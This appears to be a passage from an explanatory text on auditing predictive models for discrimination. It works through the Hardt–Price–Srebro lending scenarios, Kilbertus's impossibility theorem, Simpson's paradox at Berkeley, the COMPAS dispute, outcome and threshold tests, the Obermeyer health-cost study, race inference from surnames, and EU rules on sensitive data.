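In that example the manager falsifies a score. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) constructs a pair of scenarios in which nobody falsifies anything and the lender predicts as accurately as possible. It also proposes equalized odds and equal opportunity, which the toolkits later offered as metrics, so Hardt, Price and Srebro had no reason to exaggerate the weakness of such tests. They call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y and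 the score. Observational criteria are slightly broader, because they may also use the features.

Both scenarios fit a lender who wants to predict repayment. There are two groups of equal size, A = 1 and A = −1, and Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't.

In the *profiling* scenario, repayment differs between the groups. One feature, X₁, which the paper suggests could be the languages spoken at home, reveals a person's group but gives no further information about repayment. Another feature, X₂, which might be a record of financial activity, reflects whether the person is someone who repays, and is related to group only for that reason. A lender who wanted to be fair could use X₂ alone, but the most accurate score also uses X₁, so people get higher or lower scores because of their group.

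In the *wealth* scenario, the groups differ in wealth, X₃, and repayment depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is wealth itself, so the lender has no use for group membership, and the score does not seem directly discriminatory.

The exact definitions use σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. N(m, 1) is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1.

| | Profiling scenario | Wealth scenario |
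|---|---|---|
| Graph | A → X₁ and A → Y → X₂ | A → X₃ → Y |
| Features | X₁ = A; X₂ = Y + noise drawn from N(0, 1) | X₃ drawn from N(A + 1, 1) with probability σ(2A), otherwise from N(A − 1, 1) |
| Probability that Y = 1 | σ(2A) | σ(2X₃) |
| Most accurate score, R | X₁ + X₂, which equals A + X₂ | X₃ |
| Most accurate score that satisfies separation, R′ | X₂ | X₃ − A |

In both scenarios, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. Real groups rarely differ this much, but these values simplify the algebra.

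To show that the joint distributions of A, R and Y coincide, it is enough to compare three things:

1. *The size of the groups.* Each group is half the population in both scenarios.
2. *The spread of scores within each group.* In the profiling scenario, R = A + Y + noise. Since Y is 1 with probability σ(2A), R follows N(A + 1, 1) with that probability and N(A − 1, 1) otherwise. This is how the wealth scenario defines X₃, which is its R.
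3. *The chance of repayment for a given group and score.* In the profiling scenario, the odds that someone repays are e^(2A) before the lender looks at X₂. A record of X₂ = x multiplies these odds by the ratio of the heights at x of two bell curves, centered on 1 and −1. That ratio is e^(2x), so the odds become e^(2(A + x)), or e^(2R). In the wealth scenario the odds are e^(2X₃) by definition, which is also e^(2R).

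R′ equals R − A in both scenarios, so its distribution is also the same in both. Two applicants from different groups who both have X₂ = 0.5 get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, and their chances of repaying are 95% and 27%. In the profiling scenario they have the same financial record and differ only in group, while in the wealth scenario one of them is much richer.

If the lender accepts everyone with a score above 0, an auditor finds these rates in either scenario:

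| | Group A = 1 | Group A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate using R | 92% | 8% |
| True positive rate using R | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate using R | 50% | 2% |
| Selection rate using R′ | 76% | 24% |
| True positive rate using R′ | 84% | 84% |
| False positive rate using R′ | 16% | 16% |

R satisfies sufficiency, because the odds of repayment depend only on the score, but it fails independence and separation. R′ satisfies separation exactly, but the auditor can't tell how the lender achieved it. In the profiling scenario, R′ is the financial record, and the lender ignores group. In the wealth scenario, the lender subtracts A from each person's wealth, which lowers the scores of the richer group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". A lender can therefore have equal error rates whether it ignores group membership or uses it directly.

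Access to the features would not help much. An analyst with columns for A, X₂ and X₃ would find that X₃ = A + X₂ in every row, but could not tell from the data which variable came first. Knowing that one of them measures wealth would help, but that knowledge has to come from outside the distribution.

The profiling scenario doesn't have to be realistic to show that a test can't always tell two processes apart, because one possible pair is enough. It is less convincing as a description of lending, because its arrow from Y to X₂ makes a feature an effect of the outcome. Features usually come before the outcome that a model predicts, and a person's financial activity last year can't be an effect of a default next year. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) make this objection to a similar graph for job advertisements in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. A more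 realistic graph might contain an underlying trait, such as reliability, that influences both financial activity and default.

Hardt and colleagues concluded that their criterion can prove neither fairness nor unfairness, but can identify concerns that deserve further investigation. They preferred oblivious tests partly because going beyond them requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions.

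### Resolving variables and Theorem 1

Hardt and colleagues did not formally define the intuitive difference between the two scenarios, but Kilbertus and colleagues did. They call a variable *resolving* if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way that the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may require certain language skills, even though these often depend on country of origin. In the Berkeley admissions data, an analyst might treat department choice as resolving.

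A non-resolving variable shows *unresolved discrimination* if one can follow the arrows from A to it without passing through a resolving variable. In the graph for hiring technicians, the direct arrow from sex to decision produces unresolved discrimination. The path through the certificate does too, unless the certificate is resolving.

Under this definition, every path from the attribute is suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus warns that treating only direct effects as discriminatory is a strong moral claim, because a department that few women apply to may have been hostile to them.

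Two choices of resolving variables produce causal counterparts of familiar statistical criteria. If no variable is resolving, the definition rules out any influence of A on the decision, which resembles independence. If only the true outcome Y is resolving, the definition permits influence through Y, which resembles separation. But the causal and statistical versions can give different results. Suppose one region has more members of a certain religion because people tend to adopt the local faith, and an employer prefers applicants from that region because the job is there. Selection rates then differ by religion, although religion has no influence on the decision.

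Kilbertus and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when the resolving variables are already settled and the analyst knows the exact joint distribution of A, Y and the features. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies separation.

The proof turns the two lending scenarios into causal graphs. In Hardt and colleagues' notation, it has four steps:

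1. Give both graphs the same variables. In the wealth graph, add X₂, calculated as X₃ − A. In the profiling graph, add X₃, calculated as A + X₂. X₁ is unnecessary because it equals A.
2. Check that R is the most accurate score in each. In the wealth graph, nothing else helps to predict repayment once the lender knows X₃. In the profiling graph, the best prediction from A and X₂ is σ(2(A + X₂)), so the lender can rank people by A + X₂.
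3. Show that the distributions match. The three comparisons above establish this for A, R and Y. In both graphs X₃ equals R and X₂ equals R − A, so the match extends to the features.
4. Label X₃ as resolving. In the wealth graph, every path from A to R goes through X₃, so R shows no unresolved discrimination. In the profiling graph, the lender calculates R from A and X₂, so an arrow runs directly from A to R, and R does show it.

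An observational criterion must give the same verdict on both graphs, so it is wrong about one of them.

The last step depends on how the lender calculates the score, not just on its value. In the profiling graph, A + X₂ is the same number as X₃. If the model used only the X₃ column, every path would pass through a resolving variable, and the score would not count as discriminatory under the definition. An analyst who labels a column as resolving therefore needs to know how that column was made.

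Kilbertus and colleagues treat the case of R′ as immediate once one knows that R′ equals X₂, but it needs an extra assumption. If X₃ is the only resolving variable, R′ shows unresolved discrimination in both graphs, because in the profiling graph A influences X₂ through Y. If Y is resolving too, the verdicts on R and R′ are opposite:

| | Profiling graph | Wealth graph |
|---|---|---|
| R | Unresolved discrimination, through A → R | None |
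| R′ | None | Unresolved discrimination, through A → X₂ → R′ |

### Faithfulness and cancelling paths

The proof requires two different graphs to produce the same data, which can happen only under a special condition. A graph implies that certain variables are independent. For example, if the only connection between group and repayment runs through wealth (A → X₃ → Y), then the two are independent among people with the same wealth. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that, conversely, every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph.

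The wealth graph implies that Y is independent of A given X₃. The profiling graph implies that X₂ is independent of A given Y. The shared data satisfy both independences, but each graph implies only one of them. Both graphs therefore violate faithfulness, which requires a graph to imply every independence in the data.

In the wealth graph, group influences X₂ both through wealth and through the subtraction of A, and the two effects cancel exactly. Among people who repay, average wealth is A + 1, so subtracting A leaves an average of 1 in both groups. In the profiling graph, X₃ combines group and financial record in exactly the right proportions for predicting repayment, so also knowing a person's group doesn't improve the prediction.

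An analyst who could assume faithfulness would have grounds to reject both graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can reveal unresolved discrimination under certain known conditions. Exact cancellation may also seem too rare to worry about. Suppose one variable raises a second by 3 units and a third by 2, and a fourth equals three times the third minus twice the second. The first variable then has no overall effect on the fourth, because 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 0. Baer and colleagues, who use a similar example, consider such exact cancellation unusual unless someone carefully constructs the variables to produce it.

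People who build predictors, however, do construct their variables. As Kilbertus explains, the decision-maker chooses the equation for a prediction, while the other equations in the graph represent fixed mechanisms of the world. Suppose interviewers give two extra points to applicants with male first names, and sex affects applicants' ratings in no other way. A company could correct for this by subtracting two points from the rating of anyone with a male name. The corrected score would be independent of both name and sex, although the name would still influence it through both the interviewers' rating and the company's correction. Kilbertus and colleagues propose this kind of correction as a remedy for discrimination by proxy, so the violation of faithfulness is deliberate.

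Baer and colleagues show that a lender who enforces separation may have to do the same. In their example, a credit rating influences repayment and race influences repayment only through the rating. Suppose the amount repaid equals the rating plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Their formula for a score that satisfies separation then becomes

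score = 2 × rating − average rating of the applicant's group.

If the groups' average ratings are 6 and 4, two applicants rated 5, one from each group, get scores of 4 and 6. The lender satisfies separation by using race directly, which makes race independent of the score among people who repay the same amount. If ratings varied more in one group than the other, the lender would also have to add random noise to some people's scores. Baer and colleagues take this as evidence against separation as a criterion for lending.

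The unexplained independences in the proof are fairness criteria. The one in the wealth graph is separation for R′, and the one in the profiling graph is sufficiency for R. Developers can produce separation by imposing a fairness constraint, and sufficiency just by training an accurate model. Faithfulness is therefore a poor assumption for many systems that companies audit. HireVue, for example, penalizes differences between groups' scores during training, and LinkedIn adjusted one model's scores separately for men and women.

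The reply is less convincing for decisions that nobody has optimized. The table of blue and green applicants also violates faithfulness, because the manager's scores copy the decisions perfectly. Suppose instead that the manager is careless and writes the wrong score for one applicant in ten, whether hired or rejected:

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 54 of 58 hired (93%) | 36 of 42 hired (86%) |
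| Low score | 6 of 42 hired (14%) | 4 of 58 hired (7%) |

There is now a gap of seven percentage points among people with the same score, so the table no longer fits a company that hired on the score alone. But the company might also have considered a qualification that it did not record and that more blue applicants had.

Missing variables of this kind cause the same problem without any cancellation. The selection rates in the earlier recruitment example could come from a manager who marked women down or from one who relied on an interview grade that nobody stored. Assuming faithfulness does not help distinguish these cases if the table has no column for the grade. Audits often use very few columns, as in audit-AI's sample call.

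A more general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, suggests that such ambiguity is normal. According to the theorem, which *Causal Fairness Analysis* applies to discrimination, observational data alone can almost never show what would have happened under different circumstances. More data of the same kind do not help, so the analyst has to add assumptions about the mechanisms that generated the data.

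### The scope of the result

The theorem does not rule out reporting a disparity. The impact ratio of 0.67 for the blue and green applicants is correct in both worlds, and in either world a similar ratio for race or sex could help support a disparate-impact claim. The theorem applies when an auditor also concludes that a company did or did not discriminate because of the attribute.

A disparity can be harmful even if its cause is unknown. If a lender wrongly rejects half of the reliable borrowers in one group and 2% in another, reliable borrowers in the first group are harmed far more often by the lender's mistakes, whatever produced the difference. *Classification* also argues for measuring error rates by group because publishing them can give decision-makers a reason to collect better data and build better models. If they cannot reduce the errors for one group, they should ask whether to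 use a model for that decision at all.

It would also be a mistake to infer that no one can estimate causal effects from recorded data. The proof leaves the choice of graph open, and an analyst who can defend one graph may be able to go much further. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives a simple model in which an attribute affects a decision directly and through one mediator. Applied to hiring, the gap between men's and women's selection rates is

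gap = α + λβ,

where α is the direct effect of being a man, λ is the difference in the share of men and women who hold the certificate, and β is the effect of the certificate on the chance of acceptance. Suppose 75% of men and 30% of women hold it, and the company accepts 60% of holders and 20% of everyone else, regardless of sex. Then α = 0, λ = 0.45 and β = 0.4, and the gap is 18 percentage points. If men and women were equally likely to hold the certificate and the company favored men by 18 points, the gap would be the same.

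The gap alone cannot distinguish these cases. With a column for certificates, the analyst can estimate all three quantities, provided the causal graph is correct and no unrecorded variable confounds the comparison. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) extends this approach by splitting the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts under an assumed causal model.

The formula also shows why a gap of zero can be misleading. If the company in the first case lowered every man's chance by 18 points, it would accept 42% of men with the certificate and 2% of men without it. Its overall selection rate would be 32% for both sexes, so it would satisfy independence while discriminating directly against men. *Causal Fairness Analysis* proves that forcing the gap to zero during training is almost never enough to make the causal measures small.

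Finally, the theorem assumes that the auditor has only a fixed set of records. An auditor who can run the model can also edit its inputs, as users of the What-If Tool do. Switching A from −1 to 1 raises R by 2 in the profiling scenario with X₂ held fixed, but leaves R unchanged in the wealth scenario with X₃ held fixed. This test detects direct use of an input, but it can miss earlier use of the attribute. If the lender in the profiling scenario added A to X₂ before the data reached the model, the model would receive only the combined column, and changing A would not affect the score even though the lender had built group membership into it.

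## Errors found when the checks are applied to real decision data

In the proofs, the analyst knows the exact joint distribution and has a correct target variable and complete data on the sensitive attribute. Audits of real decisions often lack at least one of these. As the proofs imply, such audits do not identify the cause of a disparity, and they may also get its size or even its direction wrong.

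### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The impact ratio is just under 0.8 and the gap is about ten times its standard error, so a program like audit-AI would report a failure on both tests.

Berkeley's departments chose their own students, however. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest:

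| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was only 0.68 times men's, so the six departments together fail the four-fifths rule. When an auditor tests each department separately, only department A fails, because its admission rate for men was 0.76 times its rate for women.

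This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises here because men and women tended to apply to different departments. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. The other women applied to the remaining four departments, none of which admitted more than 37% of the applicants of either sex.

An analyst can remove the effect of these choices by giving both sexes the same pattern of applications. If women had applied in the men's pattern, and each department had admitted them at its actual rate for women, their overall rate would have been

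(825 × 82% + 560 × 68% + 325 × 34% + 417 × 35% + 191 × 24% + 373 × 7%) / 2,691 = 51.5%,

compared with 44.5% for the men. The size of this advantage depends on the pattern the analyst chooses. Freedman and colleagues use the pattern of all 4,526 applicants and get 43% for women and 39% for men. With the women's own pattern, both rates are about 30%. The men's advantage disappears each time, but the women's advantage comes mostly from department A, which few women applied to.

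Peter Bickel and colleagues, who published the original analysis in *Science* in 1975, found a small bias in favor of women once they allowed for differences between departments. They attributed the overall gap to upbringing and schooling that steered women towards crowded fields. This may well be right, but the analysis does not rule out discrimination by the university. Comparing applicants within each department treats the choice of department as an acceptable reason for the gap. Kilbertus warned that a department that few women apply to may have been hostile to them. If so, or if its advertisements discouraged women, the university helped to create the pattern of applications used to explain the gap. An investigator would also have to ask why the fields that women chose had so few places for each applicant.

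The data do not include applicants' qualifications either. Department A admitted about 512 men and 89 women. Suppose 512 of the men and 100 of the women who applied met its standard. The department could then have admitted every qualified man and rejected 11 qualified women, while still appearing to favor women by 20 percentage points. Such a high share of the women could be qualified if only unusually strong women applied to a department dominated by men. Under different assumptions about qualifications, the same table would be consistent with discrimination against men.

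### COMPAS and the meaning of its errors

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates it partly from a questionnaire. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* analyzes scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists matched the scores with court records and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

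| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled higher risk, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labeled low risk, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested overall | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica tested the COMPAS risk score for separation and concluded in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe defended the score on grounds of sufficiency, replying that a given score corresponded to about the same risk of rearrest regardless of race. As *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out, they disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how the tool performed.

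Black and white defendants had such different rearrest rates that COMPAS could not have had equal error rates for both groups and also a higher-risk label that was equally predictive for both. If its error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, 70% of Black defendants labeled higher risk would have been rearrested, compared with 59% of white defendants. Northpointe's critics could then have objected that the label meant something different for each group.

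Some of these figures also contain an error. ProPublica's records of new arrests ended around April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if they were scored by April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied this cut-off only to people who were not rearrested. Its dataset therefore included 998 rearrested people who were scored after the cut-off. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45% to 36%. Among "higher risk" defendants, the rearrest rate falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the gap widens from about four percentage points to six.

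The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested, and the false negative rates barely change. So ProPublica's main finding still holds, while the evidence for Northpointe's position gets slightly weaker. Northpointe had used the same data in its reply without noticing the mistake. By 2019 many researchers were using the dataset to test new fairness methods, generally accepting it as it was.

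ProPublica also tried to separate race from other influences. Its regression model used race, sex, age, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest to predict who got a higher-risk score. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score when the other factors were equal. But the 45% figure applies only to the model's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses who faced a felony charge and was not rearrested. If a white defendant has a 50% chance of a higher-risk score, the model gives an otherwise identical Black defendant a chance of about 62%, a relative increase of only 23%.

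The difference between races could also partly reflect age. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and younger adults are more likely to be rearrested. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, estimated that the COMPAS score falls steeply with age among young adults and more slowly at older ages. They criticized ProPublica for assuming a straight-line relationship. ProPublica's published model instead divides defendants into three age groups, but much of their objection still applies because the model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age.

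Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. The rule does not use race, but it fails ProPublica's test in the same direction as COMPAS, with gaps about half as large.

Rudin and colleagues also subtracted the estimated effect of age from the COMPAS score and used machine learning to predict the remainder. Adding race to the other variables barely improved the predictions (in one model, the typical error fell from 0.533 to 0.524). They inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. This is suggestive, but they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, and they could not check their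 reconstruction against Northpointe's secret formula. Neither their analysis nor ProPublica's established whether race affected the score.

Both sides also used rearrest as the target variable, which reflects the behavior of police as well as defendants. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and the police catch 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are 36% and 24%. A score that predicts these rates perfectly is calibrated, as Northpointe required, but it assigns a higher risk to the first group for the same conduct. ProPublica's method would count an offender who escaped arrest as a non-offender, so its false positive rates would be wrong too. The published error rates also did not measure how much a score influenced a judge's decision to keep someone in jail.

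### One threshold, different default rates

A common way to look for discrimination without knowing applicants' qualifications is the *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender approves only exceptionally safe women but also approves riskier men, the women it approves should default less often than the men. An outsider can therefore compare the two groups' default rates, which tests predictive parity, the part of sufficiency that concerns accepted people.

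The argument is appealing but can be wrong. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, and estimates each person's risk correctly. It receives these applications:

| Risk of default | Men | Women | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 900 | Approve |
| 8% | 500 | 100 | Approve |
| 20% | 500 | 500 | Reject |

Of the 1,000 men the lender approves, 10 of the safer borrowers and 40 of the riskier ones default, a rate of 5%. Of the 1,000 women, 18 of the safer borrowers and 8 of the riskier ones default, a rate of 2.6%. The lender applies the same threshold to everyone, but the outcome test suggests that it holds women to a stricter standard. The default rates differ because more of the approved women have a default risk far below the threshold.

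Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. A stricter standard for women would affect applicants near the margin, where the lender is almost undecided, but the default rate is an average over all approved borrowers. Facebook's method of testing posts at the cut-off avoids the problem, but it requires the system's scores, and an outside researcher usually sees only who got a loan and who repaid.

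The test can also miss discrimination, as *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes. Suppose the same lender approves men with a risk below 10% but women only with a risk below 6%. If every woman it approves has a 5% risk, approved men and women both default at a rate of 5%. The lender passes the test even though it rejects women with an 8% risk and approves men with the same risk.

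*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) studies the same question in police searches, where the outcome is whether an officer finds contraband. In one of its hypothetical examples, officers search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while they search 64% of another group and find it in 44%. These rates could arise if officers search people in the first group who seem at least 30% likely to have contraband and people in the second who seem at least 35% likely, which discriminates against the first group. They could also arise if the thresholds are 30% and 25%, which discriminates against the second. The same rates fit both sets of thresholds because the spread of these likelihoods can differ between groups. For example, one group may be better at hiding contraband, or innocent people who expect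 unfair treatment may look nervous.

The *threshold test* estimates search thresholds directly. For each traffic stop, it uses the driver's race, the police department, whether officers searched the car and whether they found anything. The model assumes that an officer estimates the probability of contraband and searches the car when that probability exceeds a threshold for drivers of that race. Different thresholds can fit the same search rates and rates of finding contraband, so the model also needs assumptions about how the probabilities vary. It assumes that their distribution has a particular bell-like or skewed shape, and that race and department have separate effects that add together. Researchers can then learn about the thresholds by comparing many departments.

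When Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test could be misleading in practice. The threshold test is an improvement if its assumptions are close to the truth, but analysts can't fully check them using the same records. The test also assumes that officers estimate risk accurately. If officers exaggerate the risk posed by Black drivers, the estimated search threshold for these drivers would be lower, and analysts could not tell from the result whether officers held a mistaken belief or were willing to search Black drivers on less evidence.

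Averages over everyone can still be informative. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Classification*, argues that a test limited to people at the margin leaves each group's distribution of risk unexamined. If far more men than women are close to the cut-off, the difference needs an explanation, which may be unfair treatment before anyone applied to the lender.

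### Missing outcomes

The outcome test at least uses outcomes that a lender can observe. Tests of separation also depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody can observe because they never received the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decisions being audited determine which outcomes get recorded.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. It approves 800 men, of whom 760 repay, and 600 women, of whom 570 repay. The repayment rate is 95% for both sexes. To calculate the true positive rate, the auditor also needs to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid:

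| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| None of the 200 men | 760/760 = 100% |
| All 200 men | 760/960 = 79% |
| None of the 400 women | 570/570 = 100% |
| 100 of the 400 women | 570/670 = 85% |
| 300 of the 400 women | 570/870 = 66% |
| All 400 women | 570/970 = 59% |

If 100 of the rejected men and 100 of the rejected women would have repaid, the lender approved 88% of the men who would repay and 85% of the women who would. If 300 of the rejected women would have repaid instead, the gap would be 23 percentage points. The lender's records are the same in both cases.

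The lender could fill the gap by using the records of similar approved applicants to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. This works only if the two groups are alike in everything that matters for repayment. A loan officer may have rejected someone because of a conversation that was not recorded in the file. The predictions would be too optimistic about rejected applicants if these conversations revealed real risks, but might be about right or even too pessimistic if they mostly revealed the officer's prejudice.

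It would be more reliable to run an experiment in which the lender approves a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores and sees who repays. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that such experiments raise ethical concerns and are rare. The lender would lose money on some of the loans, and borrowers who could not repay would be worse off. The problem is much smaller for tasks such as detecting harassment in online comments, because people can read and label a sample of all comments, including those the system did not flag.

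The COMPAS data have a version of this problem, since a defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested for a new crime. ProPublica included people who were not rearrested only if it had two years of data on them outside jail or prison, so long detentions could remove defendants from the comparison. If judges detained people partly because of their scores, the remaining defendants might not be typical of everyone the software assessed.

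### Health costs as a measure of need

An audit with complete outcome data can still miss a disparity if it measures the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to select patients with complex needs for extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

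The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The algorithm therefore came close to sufficiency for cost, the target it was built to predict, and a toolkit given only the scores and costs would have detected little miscalibration.

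Comparing patients' health gave a very different result. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results than white patients with the same score on several medical tests, such as those for diabetes and high blood pressure. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected, Black patients' share of the automatically selected group would have risen from about 18% to 47%.

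The discrepancy arose because, on average, about $1,800 less per year was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a clinic, lower trust in doctors and different treatment by doctors. Predicted cost was used as a measure of need, so accurate predictions made Black patients appear to need less care than equally sick white patients. The study is therefore good evidence that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients, but the spending gap does not show how much each reason contributed.

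A better target can reduce the problem without a fairness constraint. The researchers trained new models on the same information to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, compared with 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both cost and health, which reduced one measure of the racial gap by 84%.

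Both models could have passed a calibration test against their own target. The researchers found the fault because they had medical records as well as bills, and asked whether cost was a good measure of need. However, a count of diagnosed conditions isn't a perfect measure either. If doctors diagnose a smaller share of illnesses in Black patients than in white patients, the real difference in health at a given score would be larger than the study found.

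### Why firms often lacked race and sex

The auditors of admissions, COMPAS and the health algorithm knew the sex or race of the people in their data. Many companies did not know this about their customers, and in US lending this was mainly because of a law against discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally barred lenders from asking applicants for their race, religion, national origin or sex. The rule was meant to make it harder for loan officers to use this information, but it also made it harder for lenders to discover when their decisions disadvantaged one group.

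Mortgages were the main exception. Lenders had to request the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex for monitoring, and many had to report these data to the government. Regulation B also allowed lenders to collect the information for certain voluntary tests of their own compliance. When the main toolkits appeared, a bank could therefore usually compare approval rates by race for home loans, but often had no data on race for credit cards or car loans.

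Employers could ask job applicants to identify their sex and race, but applicants could decline. Online companies had the same difficulty. LinkedIn, for example, had a low response rate. People who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a company approves 60% of the women who disclose their sex and 40% of those who don't. If half of the women disclose it, the company will report an approval rate of 60% for women when the true rate is 50%.

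### Inferring race from names and addresses

When race is missing, auditors and regulators often estimate it. A widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with their address. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial breakdown of common surnames and of small areas, which supplies the two parts of the formula:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

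The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the person's area. The odds that the person is Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, so the estimated probability is 67%. The method assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Analysts can estimate sex from first names in a similar way, since official records list how many boys and girls received each name.

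In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used these estimates to allege that the car lender Ally had charged minority borrowers more, and Ally agreed to pay $98 million. Overestimating or underestimating a disparity can therefore have serious consequences.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains how the error arises under two ways of using the probabilities. An auditor can assign each person to a group when the probability passes a threshold, or can count a person with a 67% probability of being Black as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. The paper proves that the threshold method can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. The weighted method is also biased if race is still related to the decision among people with the same name and address.

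An example with two areas of 1,000 applicants each shows how the direction of the error can change. In the first area, 90% of applicants are Black and 10% are white, and in the second the shares are reversed. An auditor who knows only the addresses classifies everyone in the first area as Black and everyone in the second as white. One lender approves 40% of applicants in the first area and 60% in the second, whatever their race. Another approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, wherever they live.

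| Gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants | Lender that decides by area | Lender that decides by race |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 16 points | 20 points |
| Estimate from assigning people to groups | 20 points | 16 points |
| Estimate from weighting by probability | 16 points | 12.8 points |

Assigning people to groups exaggerates the gap for the lender that decides by area, because it counts the whole difference between areas as racial. It understates the gap for the lender that decides by race, because each assigned group contains some people of the other race. Weighting gives the right answer for the first lender but makes the lender that directly discriminates look better than the one that does not. An auditor can't tell which way an estimate is wrong without knowing whether decisions depended on race or on area, which is often what the audit was meant to find out.

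Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on US mortgage applications that recorded applicants' race. When they estimated race from location, assigning applicants to groups generally overstated the disparity, and the size of the overstatement depended strongly on the threshold. The weighted method tended to understate the disparity. These tendencies are a useful guide to similar data, but the example of the two lenders is a reason not to apply them as a fixed correction.

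### Collecting sensitive data in the European Union

In the European Union, the difficulty comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A company therefore needs a special legal basis to test for differences between ethnic groups. Sex and age are not special categories, so it can usually test for differences between men and women under the ordinary rules.

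The EU's AI Act originally gave such a basis only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or have them developed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, extends it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that this may give companies a clearer way to test recruitment, credit scoring and insurance pricing for discrimination.

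A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets a company use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access and reuse, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends. Even so, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists the new rules on sensitive data among the safeguards that the amendments to the Act weaken or complicate.

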